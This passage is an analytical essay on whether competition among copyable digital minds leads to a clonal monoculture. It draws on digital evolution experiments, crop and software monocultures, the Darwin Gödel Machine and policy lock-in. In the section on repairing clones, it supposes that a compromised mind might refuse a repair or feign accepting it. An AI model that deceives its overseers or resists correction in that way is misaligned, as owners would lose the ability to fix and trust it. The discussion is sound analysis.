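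The ecologist Thomas Ray produced a much richer example with Tierra, the digital world that Boudry mentions, which ran on a virtual computer. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray explains that he invented a machine language for it partly because random changes almost always break programs written for real computers, and partly to make sure that nothing could escape. Each program could write only in its own block of memory, but it could run its neighbours' instructions.

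Ray started Tierra with a single program of 80 instructions. Shorter programs take less time to copy, and Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, reported that the shortest to evolve had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Parasites also appeared. A typical one had 45 instructions and no copying routine, so it used a neighbour's. When parasites became common, they ran short of hosts and declined, and parasites and hosts could coexist in cycles. If speed had been all that mattered, Tierra might have ended up full of very short programs.

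Hosts in Tierra then evolved immunity, and parasites evolved ways around it. Some hosts became hyper-parasites, which captured the processing time of any parasite that tried to use their code. They could drive the parasites extinct, and without parasites to maintain variety, the community became genetically uniform. Its members then evolved to reproduce only in cooperation with each other, until cheats invaded.

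Avida, the digital world used in the survival-of-the-flattest experiments, allows more controlled tests. In *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity* (Zaman, Devangam and Ofria, 2011), each host had to perform at least one of nine logical tasks to obtain a resource it needed to reproduce. A parasite could infect any host that shared a task with it, and it took 80% of the host's processing time. A host could escape by switching to a different task, but parasites could then evolve to perform that task too.

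The researchers ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, and classified hosts by the tasks they could perform. They measured diversity with the Shannon index, which rises with the number of types and with how evenly hosts are spread among them. Parasites raised the index by 1.78. Because the index is logarithmic, this means roughly six times as many effective types of host.

They also turned off mutation for the second half of each run, so every copy was exact, as it would be for digital minds. Parasites still raised the index by 1.15, equivalent to about three times as many effective types. This is good evidence that an advantage to rarity can preserve existing variety without copying errors. But the parasites had stopped mutating too, and people who attack digital minds would keep inventing new methods. The comparison also leaves out populations in which the parasites died out.

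Parasites can become less specialised over time. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, found that parasites often evolved to perform four or five tasks, including some that few hosts still used. A host could then escape only by evolving a task that no parasite performed, usually a harder one. Hosts evolved the hardest of the nine tasks in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

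In another version of the experiment, the researchers picked a single resistant host at each step, then a single parasite that could infect it, and discarded the rest. The hosts ended up no more complex than those that had never been exposed to parasites. An owner who responded to each new scam by cloning the one mind that saw through it and deleting the others would be doing much the same thing. The clones would be safe from that scam, but the owner would have lost the variety that might have helped against the next one.

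### Corn and computers

In 1970 southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 15% of the American corn crop, worth around a billion dollars, and more than half the crop in some parts of the South. At least 80% of the country's hybrid corn shared one type of cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus. Plants with this cytoplasm produced no pollen, which saved seed companies from removing tassels by hand to control which plants bred. A new strain of the fungus that causes the blight made a toxin that was especially harmful to these plants. Researchers in the Philippines had reported in 1961 that corn with this cytoplasm was unusually susceptible to the disease.

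Farmers grew many hybrids with different nuclear genes, so the plants weren't clones, and the crop would have looked varied in a seed catalogue. The epidemic is therefore a better model of a module that has spread through many lineages than of one lineage that has replaced the others.

In September 2003 the security expert Dan Geer and six co-authors made a similar case about software in the report *CyberInsecurity*. Most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, so a single virus or worm could attack most of them at once. They wanted governments to treat this dominance as a security problem. Scott Charney of Microsoft objected that wider use of Linux, a rival operating system, would produce only a "duoculture", which wouldn't stop a skilled attacker.

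Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later accepted several criticisms. In a 2010 essay he wrote that computers with the same operating system still have different settings, networks and antivirus software, which is partly why the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Running two systems also takes more expertise than running one, and a single system that experts have secured can be safer than two that amateurs manage. An attacker who needs only one way in also has more options when a network contains several kinds of machine.

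Copies of one digital mind could be more alike than two office computers, which weakens Schneier's point about settings. His point about expertise applies well to clans, since a clan could have the resources to study its own weaknesses in great detail.

The protection that variety gives depends on how an attack spreads. Suppose each compromised mind tries to compromise five others before anyone stops it, and the attack works only on members of one clan. If that clan makes up 50% of the population, each success leads to an average of 2.5 more, and the attack spreads. If the population is instead split into ten equal clans, each success leads to an average of 0.5 more, and the attack dies out.

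Computer worms can try so many addresses that vulnerable computers get little protection from being rare. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Only about 75,000 computers were vulnerable, or roughly one in every 57,000 possible internet addresses, but Slammer tried random addresses so quickly that it found at least 90% of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

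### Repairing every clone at once

A monoculture of digital minds would be easier to attack than a varied population, but also easier to repair. Corn growers couldn't repair a plant, and replacing the susceptible seed took more than one season. The owner of a million clones could work out a repair on one of them, test it on a few others, and then copy it to the rest, expecting them to respond in the same way. A population of 1,000 different lineages might need 1,000 different repairs.

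But an attack may spread before the repair does. Suppose one clone in a clan of a million is compromised, and the number of compromised clones doubles at regular intervals. After about 17 doublings, it reaches 100,000, a tenth of the clan. If the owner needs an hour to make and install a repair, each doubling must take more than about three and a half minutes to keep losses below a tenth. Infections by the Slammer worm at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, so 17 doublings would have taken less than two and a half minutes.

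Having a repair ready isn't always enough. Six months before Slammer spread, Microsoft had published a repair for the flaw the worm exploited, but many owners hadn't installed it. A single owner of a whole clan could avoid that delay. But a digital mind that an attacker had already persuaded might refuse the repair or pretend to have accepted it. An attack that stayed hidden long enough could also get into the saved copies the owner would use to restore the clan.

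The system that delivers repairs can also be a shared weakness. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attacker was involved. The company withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but people had to fix many of the machines by hand. Releasing repairs in stages would limit such damage, but it would also give an attack more time.

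On balance, fast repair makes a monoculture much less vulnerable to slow attacks and to faults that somebody notices early, but it does little against very fast attacks or flaws that every copy shares and none can detect.

### Why the risk might not stop the winner

The danger a monoculture poses to everyone may not slow the lineage that is taking over. In the Price equation, a lineage's share changes according to its fitness relative to the average, w/w̄. Suppose one lineage becomes so common that a flaw in its members brings down the payment network that all minds depend on, and half of every lineage has to shut down. Each lineage's fitness falls by half, and so does the average, so the lineage that caused the collapse keeps the share it had before.

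If the disaster hits only the clan itself, selection does act against the clan, but perhaps not strongly enough to stop it from spreading. Suppose a clan grows 1% faster per round than its rivals and loses 90% of its members in a disaster every 1,000 rounds. Between disasters its numbers grow about 20,000-fold relative to its rivals, so each disaster still leaves it with a gain of about 2,000-fold. Disasters would have to come about every 230 rounds to cancel the advantage.

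A disaster that killed the whole clan would be different, but it might come too late to save any other lineage. If such disasters strike on average once in 2,000 rounds, a clan that needs 1,150 rounds to grow from a thousandth of the population to 99% has a 56% chance of doing so before one strikes, and the disaster would then kill nearly everyone.

The seed companies of the 1960s were in a similar position. Each saved labour every year by using the same cytoplasm, but the risk of an epidemic grew with the total area planted, and farmers and their customers bore most of that risk. A single company that avoided the cytoplasm would have had to pay for the extra labour and would hardly have reduced the national risk. Owners of digital minds would have the same reason to choose the best clone, unless insurers or regulators made them pay for the added danger. Lineages that accept slower growth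 in return for fewer disasters practise what biologists call bet-hedging, which can succeed if disasters are frequent enough.

### Newcomers and savings

New lineages can keep a population mixed if they arrive before the last successful one has finished spreading. Suppose a new lineage appears every 100 rounds, and each grows one percentage point faster than the one before. Average growth then rises by 0.0001 per round. By Fisher's theorem, the variance in growth rates settles at about the same figure, so the standard deviation is about one percentage point. The lineages' shares follow a bell curve, and the effective number of lineages is about 3.5. If new lineages arrive every ten rounds, it is about 11. The effective number rises only with the square root of the arrival rate, so maintaining 100 effective lineages would take about eight new ones every round, each growing faster than the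 one before.

These newcomers also have to come from outside the winner's lineage, which includes any redesigned version of the winner. Independent founders might be newly scanned people or AI systems trained from scratch, and either could be expensive. If owners clone only the top tenth of minds each round, a winner's copies fill a thousand places in three rounds, leaving newcomers almost no time.

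Experience with digital evolution suggests that novelty may also run out. Taylor and colleagues report that many systems produce an initial burst of interesting activity, then stop producing anything qualitatively new. Designers with foresight might do better, but only if they kept founding separate lineages.

Savings protect losers more directly. A lineage that owns its hardware and can pay for power and repairs doesn't need to win any contest to keep running. But ownership preserves the number of lineages much better than it preserves their shares. Suppose 1,000 lineages own equal parts of half the world's hardware, and one of them wins all the work on the other half. All 1,000 survive, but the effective number of lineages is only about 4.

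Even that effective number could fall, because wealth grows too. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry treat money as a replicator, since interest produces more money, which also earns interest. If one lineage earns a return one percentage point higher than the others and reinvests all of it, its share of the hardware will approach 100%, even though no other lineage has become poorer. A smaller lineage's savings also depend on someone enforcing its property rights against a much larger clan.

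### What each outcome requires

A single clone and a few hundred clans require different versions of the five premises:

| Premise | For a single clone | For a few hundred clans |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking of minds | Must hold across all tasks, unless size brings a big enough advantage of its own | Must hold only within each occupation |
| No advantage when rare | Any advantage must be smaller than the winner's lead | A moderate advantage is compatible, and may help |
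| Growth at least exponential | Must hold for the winner until it fills nearly every place | Must hold only until a clan fills its own occupation |
| Rivals arise slowly | Must hold for independent lineages | Must hold, or clans would keep replacing one another |
| Losers keep no resources | Losers may keep some, provided their share shrinks towards zero | Losers may keep some, though many tiny lineages would then survive as well |

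A single clone is the less likely outcome, mainly because one mind would have to win in every large trade. On the figures used here, the general clan would have to overcome a gap of more than 20% in a typical trade. Redesign or increasing returns to size might close that gap. Increasing returns would be more worrying, because the winner could then be whichever clan grew large first.

Hanson's forecast of a few hundred dominant clans assumes much less, only that different minds are best at different jobs and that employers can tell who is best at each job and copy them. Parasites and a demand for second opinions might add a few clans per occupation and still leave a small number of clans dominant.

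## Keeping variety on purpose

Nobody has to accept the mix of minds that competition produces. People, or digital minds themselves, could preserve variety in four ways:

- They could store complete minds in an archive and restart them when needed.
- They could keep minds running that don't earn enough to pay for their hardware, and make up the difference.
- When searching for better minds, they could use a method that rewards candidates for being different as well as for being good.
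- They could run a mix of types because the mix earns more than any single type does.

### Archives

Biologists already store living things. Gene banks keep seeds in cold rooms, but the seeds slowly die, so staff must occasionally grow new plants and collect fresh seed. Each time, they may lose a rare gene. Richard Lenski's laboratory freezes samples of its evolving *E. coli* every 500 generations and can thaw an ancestor to compete against its descendants.

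An archive of digital minds would work like Lenski's freezer, except that the stored minds would not decay. Error checking makes copying exact, so the keepers could move a mind to new disks as often as they liked. A mind restarted after 1,000 years would have every memory it had when it stopped. Storage might also be cheap. At an assumed price of $20 a terabyte, the disks for keeping a 125-terabyte mind at three sites would cost $7,500.

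But a mind doesn't learn while it is stored. In the earlier cloning example, mind B scored 70, gained two points a round, and lost its place to copies of a mind that scored 80. An owner who had archived B could restart it 20 rounds later, but it would still score 70, whereas it would have reached 110 if it had kept running. Stored minds would also have no defence against parasites and frauds that had appeared since they stopped.

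An archive also doesn't maintain variety among the minds that are running. If one lineage holds every place and the other 999 are on disk, the effective number of running lineages is 1. A restarted mind would face the same competition that removed it, so it would soon lose its place again unless conditions had changed or someone supported it.

An archive meant as insurance against the failure of a clonal monoculture also needs keepers from outside the dominant lineage, who could be humans. If copies of the dominant mind look after the archive, a flaw that disables every copy will leave no one to restart the archived minds.

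Whether an archive is enough depends on why people want variety. It may satisfy someone who wants a reserve against disaster, but it offers much less to someone who values having many kinds of mind alive, since a file on a disk has no experiences.

### Supporting minds at a cost

Keeping less competitive minds running takes more resources. In the standard case of 1,000 lineages, the faster half gains about 0.4% of all places from the slower half in one round. An authority could keep the lineages equal by moving that share back each round.

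Under this management, the population also loses the faster growth that selection would have produced. If hardware were plentiful, an unmanaged population would be 13% larger than the managed one after 50 rounds and about 64% larger after 100. If owners cloned the top tenth of minds every round, the authority would have to move 90% of the places back each time.

Guaranteeing every lineage a minimum share would take less hardware. Suppose each of 999 losing lineages gets one place in 10,000, and the winner takes the rest. This uses about 10% of the hardware and keeps every lineage from dying out, but the effective number is only 1.23. Keeping the winner from dominating would take much more, since raising the effective number to 100 would mean giving about 90% of the places to the other lineages.

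### Searching for difference

Programmers have faced a smaller version of this problem with genetic algorithms, which often converge too early on a mediocre solution. Several of their remedies would also work on digital minds.

David Goldberg and Jon Richardson introduced fitness sharing in 1987. The program measures how different each pair of candidates is, as a distance d. Two candidates closer than some radius R count as neighbours, to the degree 1 − d/R, so an exact copy counts as 1 and anything beyond the radius as 0. The program adds up these values for each candidate, counting the candidate itself, and divides its score by the total:

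shared score = score/(sum of neighbour values)

Under fitness sharing, ten identical minds that score 90 each get a shared score of 9, while a mind that scores 30 and has no neighbours keeps its 30. The unusual mind therefore gets more copies, until those copies lower its shared score. If these are the only two kinds of mind, their shared scores are equal when the better kind is three times as common, so a population of 1,000 would settle at 750 of the better kind and 250 of the other. The programmer deliberately builds in this advantage for rare minds. Abrantes and colleagues' merging program uses a similar rule.

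A program can maintain variety by dividing the candidates into separate groups, called islands, running selection inside each one, and occasionally copying a good candidate from one island to another. Suppose 1,000 minds live on ten islands of 100, each island clones its top tenth every round, and every 50 rounds each island sends a copy of its best mind to the next island in a ring. In a single population, the best mind would fill all 1,000 places in three rounds. With islands, it fills its own island in two rounds but takes about 450 rounds to reach the last one.

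Islands keep variety between groups but not within them. Each island soon contains copies of only one mind, so ten islands hold at most ten kinds. Islands help most if their inhabitants learn or are redesigned before the best mind reaches them, because they may have become better than it by then. Stopping migration altogether would preserve these kinds, but an island that had settled on a poor mind would be stuck with it.

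Novelty search ignores the goal completely. In *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), the tasks include steering a robot through a maze. An ordinary program would reward robots for ending up close to the exit. In a deceptive maze, that draws them into dead ends that happen to be near it, and the way out begins by leading away from the exit. Novelty search proceeds differently:

1. The programmer decides how to describe behaviour. For the maze, the description can be the place where the robot stops.
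2. The program runs every robot and records where it stopped.
3. It compares each stopping place with those of the other robots and with an archive of earlier ones, and takes the average distance to the nearest few. This average is the robot's novelty score.
4. It breeds from the robots with the highest scores, adds the most novel behaviours to the archive, and repeats until some robot happens to reach the exit.

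Each robot's score is the average distance from where it stops to where its three nearest predecessors stopped. A robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 centimetres from them scores 2, while one that stops 40, 50 and 60 centimetres away in an empty corridor scores 50, even if it has moved away from the exit. As dead ends fill up, robots that stop there score almost nothing, and later robots spread into the rest of the maze. Lehman and Stanley found that this worked better than rewarding progress, both in mazes and in teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

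Mouret and Clune (2015) note in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that the method does badly when the space of possible behaviours is very large. There are endlessly many new ways for a mind to be useless, so an owner who rewarded novelty alone would mostly get strange minds that couldn't do any job.

Mouret and Clune describe MAP-Elites, a method that looks for the best candidate of each kind. Suppose an owner wants accurate translators and cares about two other traits, speed and formality. The owner divides each trait into ten bands, which gives a grid of 100 cells. The program makes some random translators, tests them, and puts each in the cell that matches its speed and formality, keeping only the most accurate one in each cell. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the translator there, and tests the copy to find which cell it belongs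 in. If that cell is empty or holds a less accurate translator, the program puts the copy there and discards any previous occupant. Otherwise it discards the copy.

A brilliant slow translator therefore never displaces a mediocre fast one, because they don't compete for the same cell. Some cells may stay empty because no translator can be built with that combination of traits. The method can also improve quality, since an altered copy sometimes lands in a distant cell and is the best yet found there. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together produced better results in each cell than searching them one by one, though they call their own data preliminary.

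If the program made only exact copies, the grid would never change after the first round, so with digital minds, redesign or learning would have to supply new candidates. Even a full grid may contain few lineages, since one versatile ancestor could have descendants in all 100 cells.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers have combined an archive with AI systems that redesign themselves. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

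The system starts with one coding agent, which is a language model plus a small program that lets it read, edit and run code. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from the archive, and that agent studies a record of its test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a child. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. The system is more likely to pick agents with high scores and less likely to pick agents that already have many working children, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked.

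The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller set of 50 exercises:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 exercises |
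|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but always modify the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without an archive, one bad edit damages every later agent. Always modifying the best agent solves that problem, since the system can go back to an earlier version, and this accounts for about 17 of the 27 points the archive adds on SWE-bench. The other ten come from also building on agents that weren't the best. This benefit of variety is less certain, because the matching gap on Polyglot is only four exercises out of 50. But the family tree provides some direct evidence for it, since two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents, and a system that always modified the top scorer would have passed over them.

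Later systems, including the sharing agents of Weng and colleagues, have kept the archive. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, also describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent and its descendants (its clade) are. This measure resembles Harris's lineage exponent, and it should protect an agent that scores badly but has promising children.

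The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to decide what an agent should improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite that procedure as well, and tested the result outside programming. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and another was to write the reward that a simulated four-legged robot learns from. Over five runs of each version, the median scores with the archive were 0.710 for paper review and 0.372 for robotics, compared with 0.0 and 0.116 without it. The gap in paper review exaggerates the difference in ability, because the starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. Results without the archive also varied a lot, with a confidence interval of 0 to 0.56 for paper review.

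In all of these experiments, variety helped a search towards a fixed goal. The researchers chose the tests, paid for the computing, and kept weaker agents in the archive, so the high scorers couldn't push them out. In open competition, a lineage that kept weaker versions of itself would have to pay for them, while its rivals could spend the same money on copies of their best mind. The agents also had little variety by descent. Every agent in a Darwin Gödel Machine comes from a single ancestor and rewrites itself using the same unchanging language model, so the effective number of lineages was one throughout.

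### A mix that pays for itself

Variety survives competition most easily when it is an advantage, as bet-hedging can be when conditions change. Some desert plants, for example, make seeds that sprout in different years, so that one drought can't kill them all. Variety can benefit digital minds for the same reason.

Suppose one type of mind multiplies by 1.5 in condition A and by 0.6 in condition B, and another type does the reverse. If the conditions are equally common, each type multiplies by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds on average, a loss of about 5% a round. An owner who starts with 50 minds of each type has 75 of one and 30 of the other after a round of A, or 105 in total. The owner then restores the balance by replacing 22 or 23 minds from the larger group with copies of the other type. A round of B also turns 100 minds into 105, so the mix grows 5% every round, although each type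 would shrink on its own.

Rebalancing is essential because both populations shrink if an owner starts with half of each type and then leaves them alone. Desert plants rebalance because every plant produces both sorts of seed, but exact copies can't do that, so someone has to rebalance them deliberately. This is easy with digital minds, because an owner can replace one type with fully trained copies of the other within a round.

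That speed also allows a strategy of running only one type, keeping the other in an archive, and switching everything to whichever did better in the last round. The table compares the strategies over ten rounds of A, then over ten rounds of A followed by ten of B. The switching strategy starts with the type suited to A.

| Strategy | Long-run growth per round, conditions random | After ten rounds of A | After ten more rounds of B |
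|---|---|---|---|
| Only the type suited to A | −5% | 58-fold | 0.35-fold |
| Half of each, never rebalanced | −5% | 29-fold | 0.35-fold |
| Half of each, rebalanced every round | +5% | 1.6-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Switch to last round's better type | −5% | 58-fold | about 1,300-fold |

When a coin toss decides each round's conditions, last round's winner doesn't help predict the next, and the rebalanced mix is the only one of these strategies that grows. When conditions last for many rounds, switching is far better. It beats the even mix if a condition carries over to the next round more than about 61% of the time. Exact copying therefore weakens the case for running a mix when conditions change slowly, because an archive can serve the same purpose with fewer resources. However, the stored type would need to be up to date, and its skills might be outdated after ten rounds in storage.

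The mix also stops being the best choice if one condition is much more common than the other. Once A comes up in more than about 71% of rounds, an owner does best over the long run with only the type suited to A. There may be many cases like this, where variety is worth keeping in case of a rare disaster but no one can make money from it in ordinary times.

### Losing ground to rivals

The main objection to preserving variety is that those who do it lose ground to those who don't. This is true even of the profitable mix. Suppose the mix and the specialist begin with 500 places each. If condition A lasts ten rounds, the specialist ends up with about 97% of the places. If it lasts 20, the mix's share falls to less than one place in 1,000, and the mix dies out before condition B arrives. Where variety only slows growth, the loss is more gradual but never reverses. If a country gives up 1% of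 growth a round to support uncompetitive minds, and a rival of equal size doesn't, the first country has 1% of their combined population after about 460 rounds.

One reply is that variety brings an advantage in the long run. The bet-hedging example supports this when conditions change often enough, and so does the Darwin Gödel Machine, where agents with mediocre scores led to the best one. But the varied group has to survive until the advantage arrives, and the advantage has to go to that group. If a disaster strikes every group equally, or if rivals can copy a useful mind as soon as someone finds it, the varied group gains no advantage over its rivals. A group can improve its chances by keeping a reserve that is protected from competition, such as an archive and enough savings to restart it.

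Lineages could also agree to give up the same share of growth, say 1%, to keep variety, so that none falls behind the others. Each would still gain by cheating, so the agreement needs inspections and penalties. If inspectors catch a cheat in one round out of ten, the fine has to exceed a tenth of the cheat's places to outweigh an extra 1% of growth every round. Shulman's joint inspection teams might carry out the inspections. Newcomers who never signed are a harder problem, because they can grow at the full rate until someone makes them join.

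Measures that demand little of each clan are easier to agree on. Ten clans could store copies of one another's founding minds at almost no cost, and would gain little by cheating. An agreement that the largest clan must stop growing would be harder to reach, because that clan would give up a great deal and is also the one best able to refuse.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the 2004 essay in which he imagined minds dissolving into modules, Bostrom argued that if evolution is leading to a terrible outcome, the only way to avoid that outcome in the long run is to control evolution. He thought this would require a "singleton", a world order with a single effective decision-maker at the highest level, such as a world government. It could tax the fastest-growing minds to support the others, or forbid some kinds of copying. With no rival outside its control, it could accept the resulting losses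 without being overtaken.

A singleton is a good answer to the objection about losing ground because it removes the competitor, but everything then depends on one decision-maker. A singleton that preferred docile minds could eliminate the others faster than any market would, and nobody could preserve them elsewhere. Selection would also continue inside the government. If its officials were digital minds, and those who won more budget and staff were copied, the government's aims could gradually change even if its laws did not. Bostrom argues that steering evolution requires a singleton, which leaves open whether a particular singleton would steer it well.

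### Copying the policy itself

A policy of preserving variety has to last as long as the competition it restrains. "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers how long an institution could keep its aims if it had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the range of mental work people do. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors understand the founding aims differently. They argue that AGI would remove these causes. An institution could store a detailed description of complex values digitally, protect it with error correction, and keep copies in many places. They conclude that the institution could then be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent agents would interrupt it, and that it might last for millions of years.

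The storage part of the argument is strong. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of losing its copy in any year, independently of the others, and the surviving sites replace lost copies at the end of the year. With three sites, the chance of losing every copy in the same year is one in a million, so the chance of losing the policy over a million years is 63%. With five sites, the chance over a million years falls to about 0.01%.

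It is easier to preserve a law's text than the way officials interpret it. A law that protects "every distinct kind of mind" needs someone to decide whether two fine-tuned copies are distinct, and later whether a merged mind counts as one kind or two. If the goals of digital officials were stored in a separate file, the institution could protect that file and let the officials learn freely. Hanson objected to Shulman's superorganisms on the grounds that values may not be separable from the rest of a mind in this way. An official that learns enough to judge new cases might then come to judge the old ones differently.

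To check whether its current officials have drifted, an institution could restart exact stored copies of the minds that wrote a policy, explain a new case to each separately, and compare their answers with the officials' answers. The copies wouldn't have drifted, but they would know nothing about the world since they were stopped, and whoever briefed them could influence their answers.

To keep the policy steady, the institution would fill its important posts with copies of a few trusted minds and reset them often. These guardians of variety elsewhere would vary little themselves, so an argument that misled one would probably mislead them all. Guardians from several lineages would be harder to deceive, but would disagree more about what the policy means.

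An unchanging policy could also preserve the wrong things. If a policy written in the first year listed 1,000 lineages, the institution might support only those for a million years and let every later kind die out. Allowing amendments avoids this but gives intelligent agents a legal way to abolish the policy.

### Who chooses

All these methods need someone to decide which differences matter. In MAP-Elites, the user picks the traits that define the grid. If the translators' owner picks speed and formality, the program will never keep a translator for its sense of humour or its unusual way of checking facts. Mouret and Clune claim only that the results are diverse in the chosen traits.

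So variety that one designer has chosen can be much narrower than it looks, especially if all the minds share a base model. One test is to see how often they fail together. Suppose each of two minds gets 10% of questions wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on 1% of questions. If both are wrong on 8%, the correlation between their mistakes, ρ, is about 0.78. When n minds all have this correlation with each other, pooling their answers reduces error about as much as pooling

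n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent minds would. For 100 minds with a correlation of 0.78, that comes to about 1.3. If the correlation were 0.1, it would be about nine. Even this test only covers the questions that someone thought to ask.

Splitting the decision among several choosers would help, if they have separate budgets and don't all use the same benchmark. A lottery would help preserve traits that nobody has thought of. If an archive has room for 100 lineages out of 1,000, and the keepers choose at random, a trait found in 50 lineages has a better than 99% chance of surviving in at least one. A trait found in only ten has about a 65% chance. Choosing the 100 best performers gives no such assurance, because a trait that doesn't help with today's tests, or slightly hurts, may be missing from all of them. The lottery would also save many minds that turn out to be useless, so it suits archives,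 where a place costs a few thousand dollars, better than it suits hardware that runs minds.

Some emulations would be glad to have a stored copy, but others might object to strangers restarting them centuries later, when everyone they knew was gone, as a precaution against a failure in another clan. If the keepers respected refusals, the archive would contain only the kinds of mind that consent to being archived, which is itself a form of selection.
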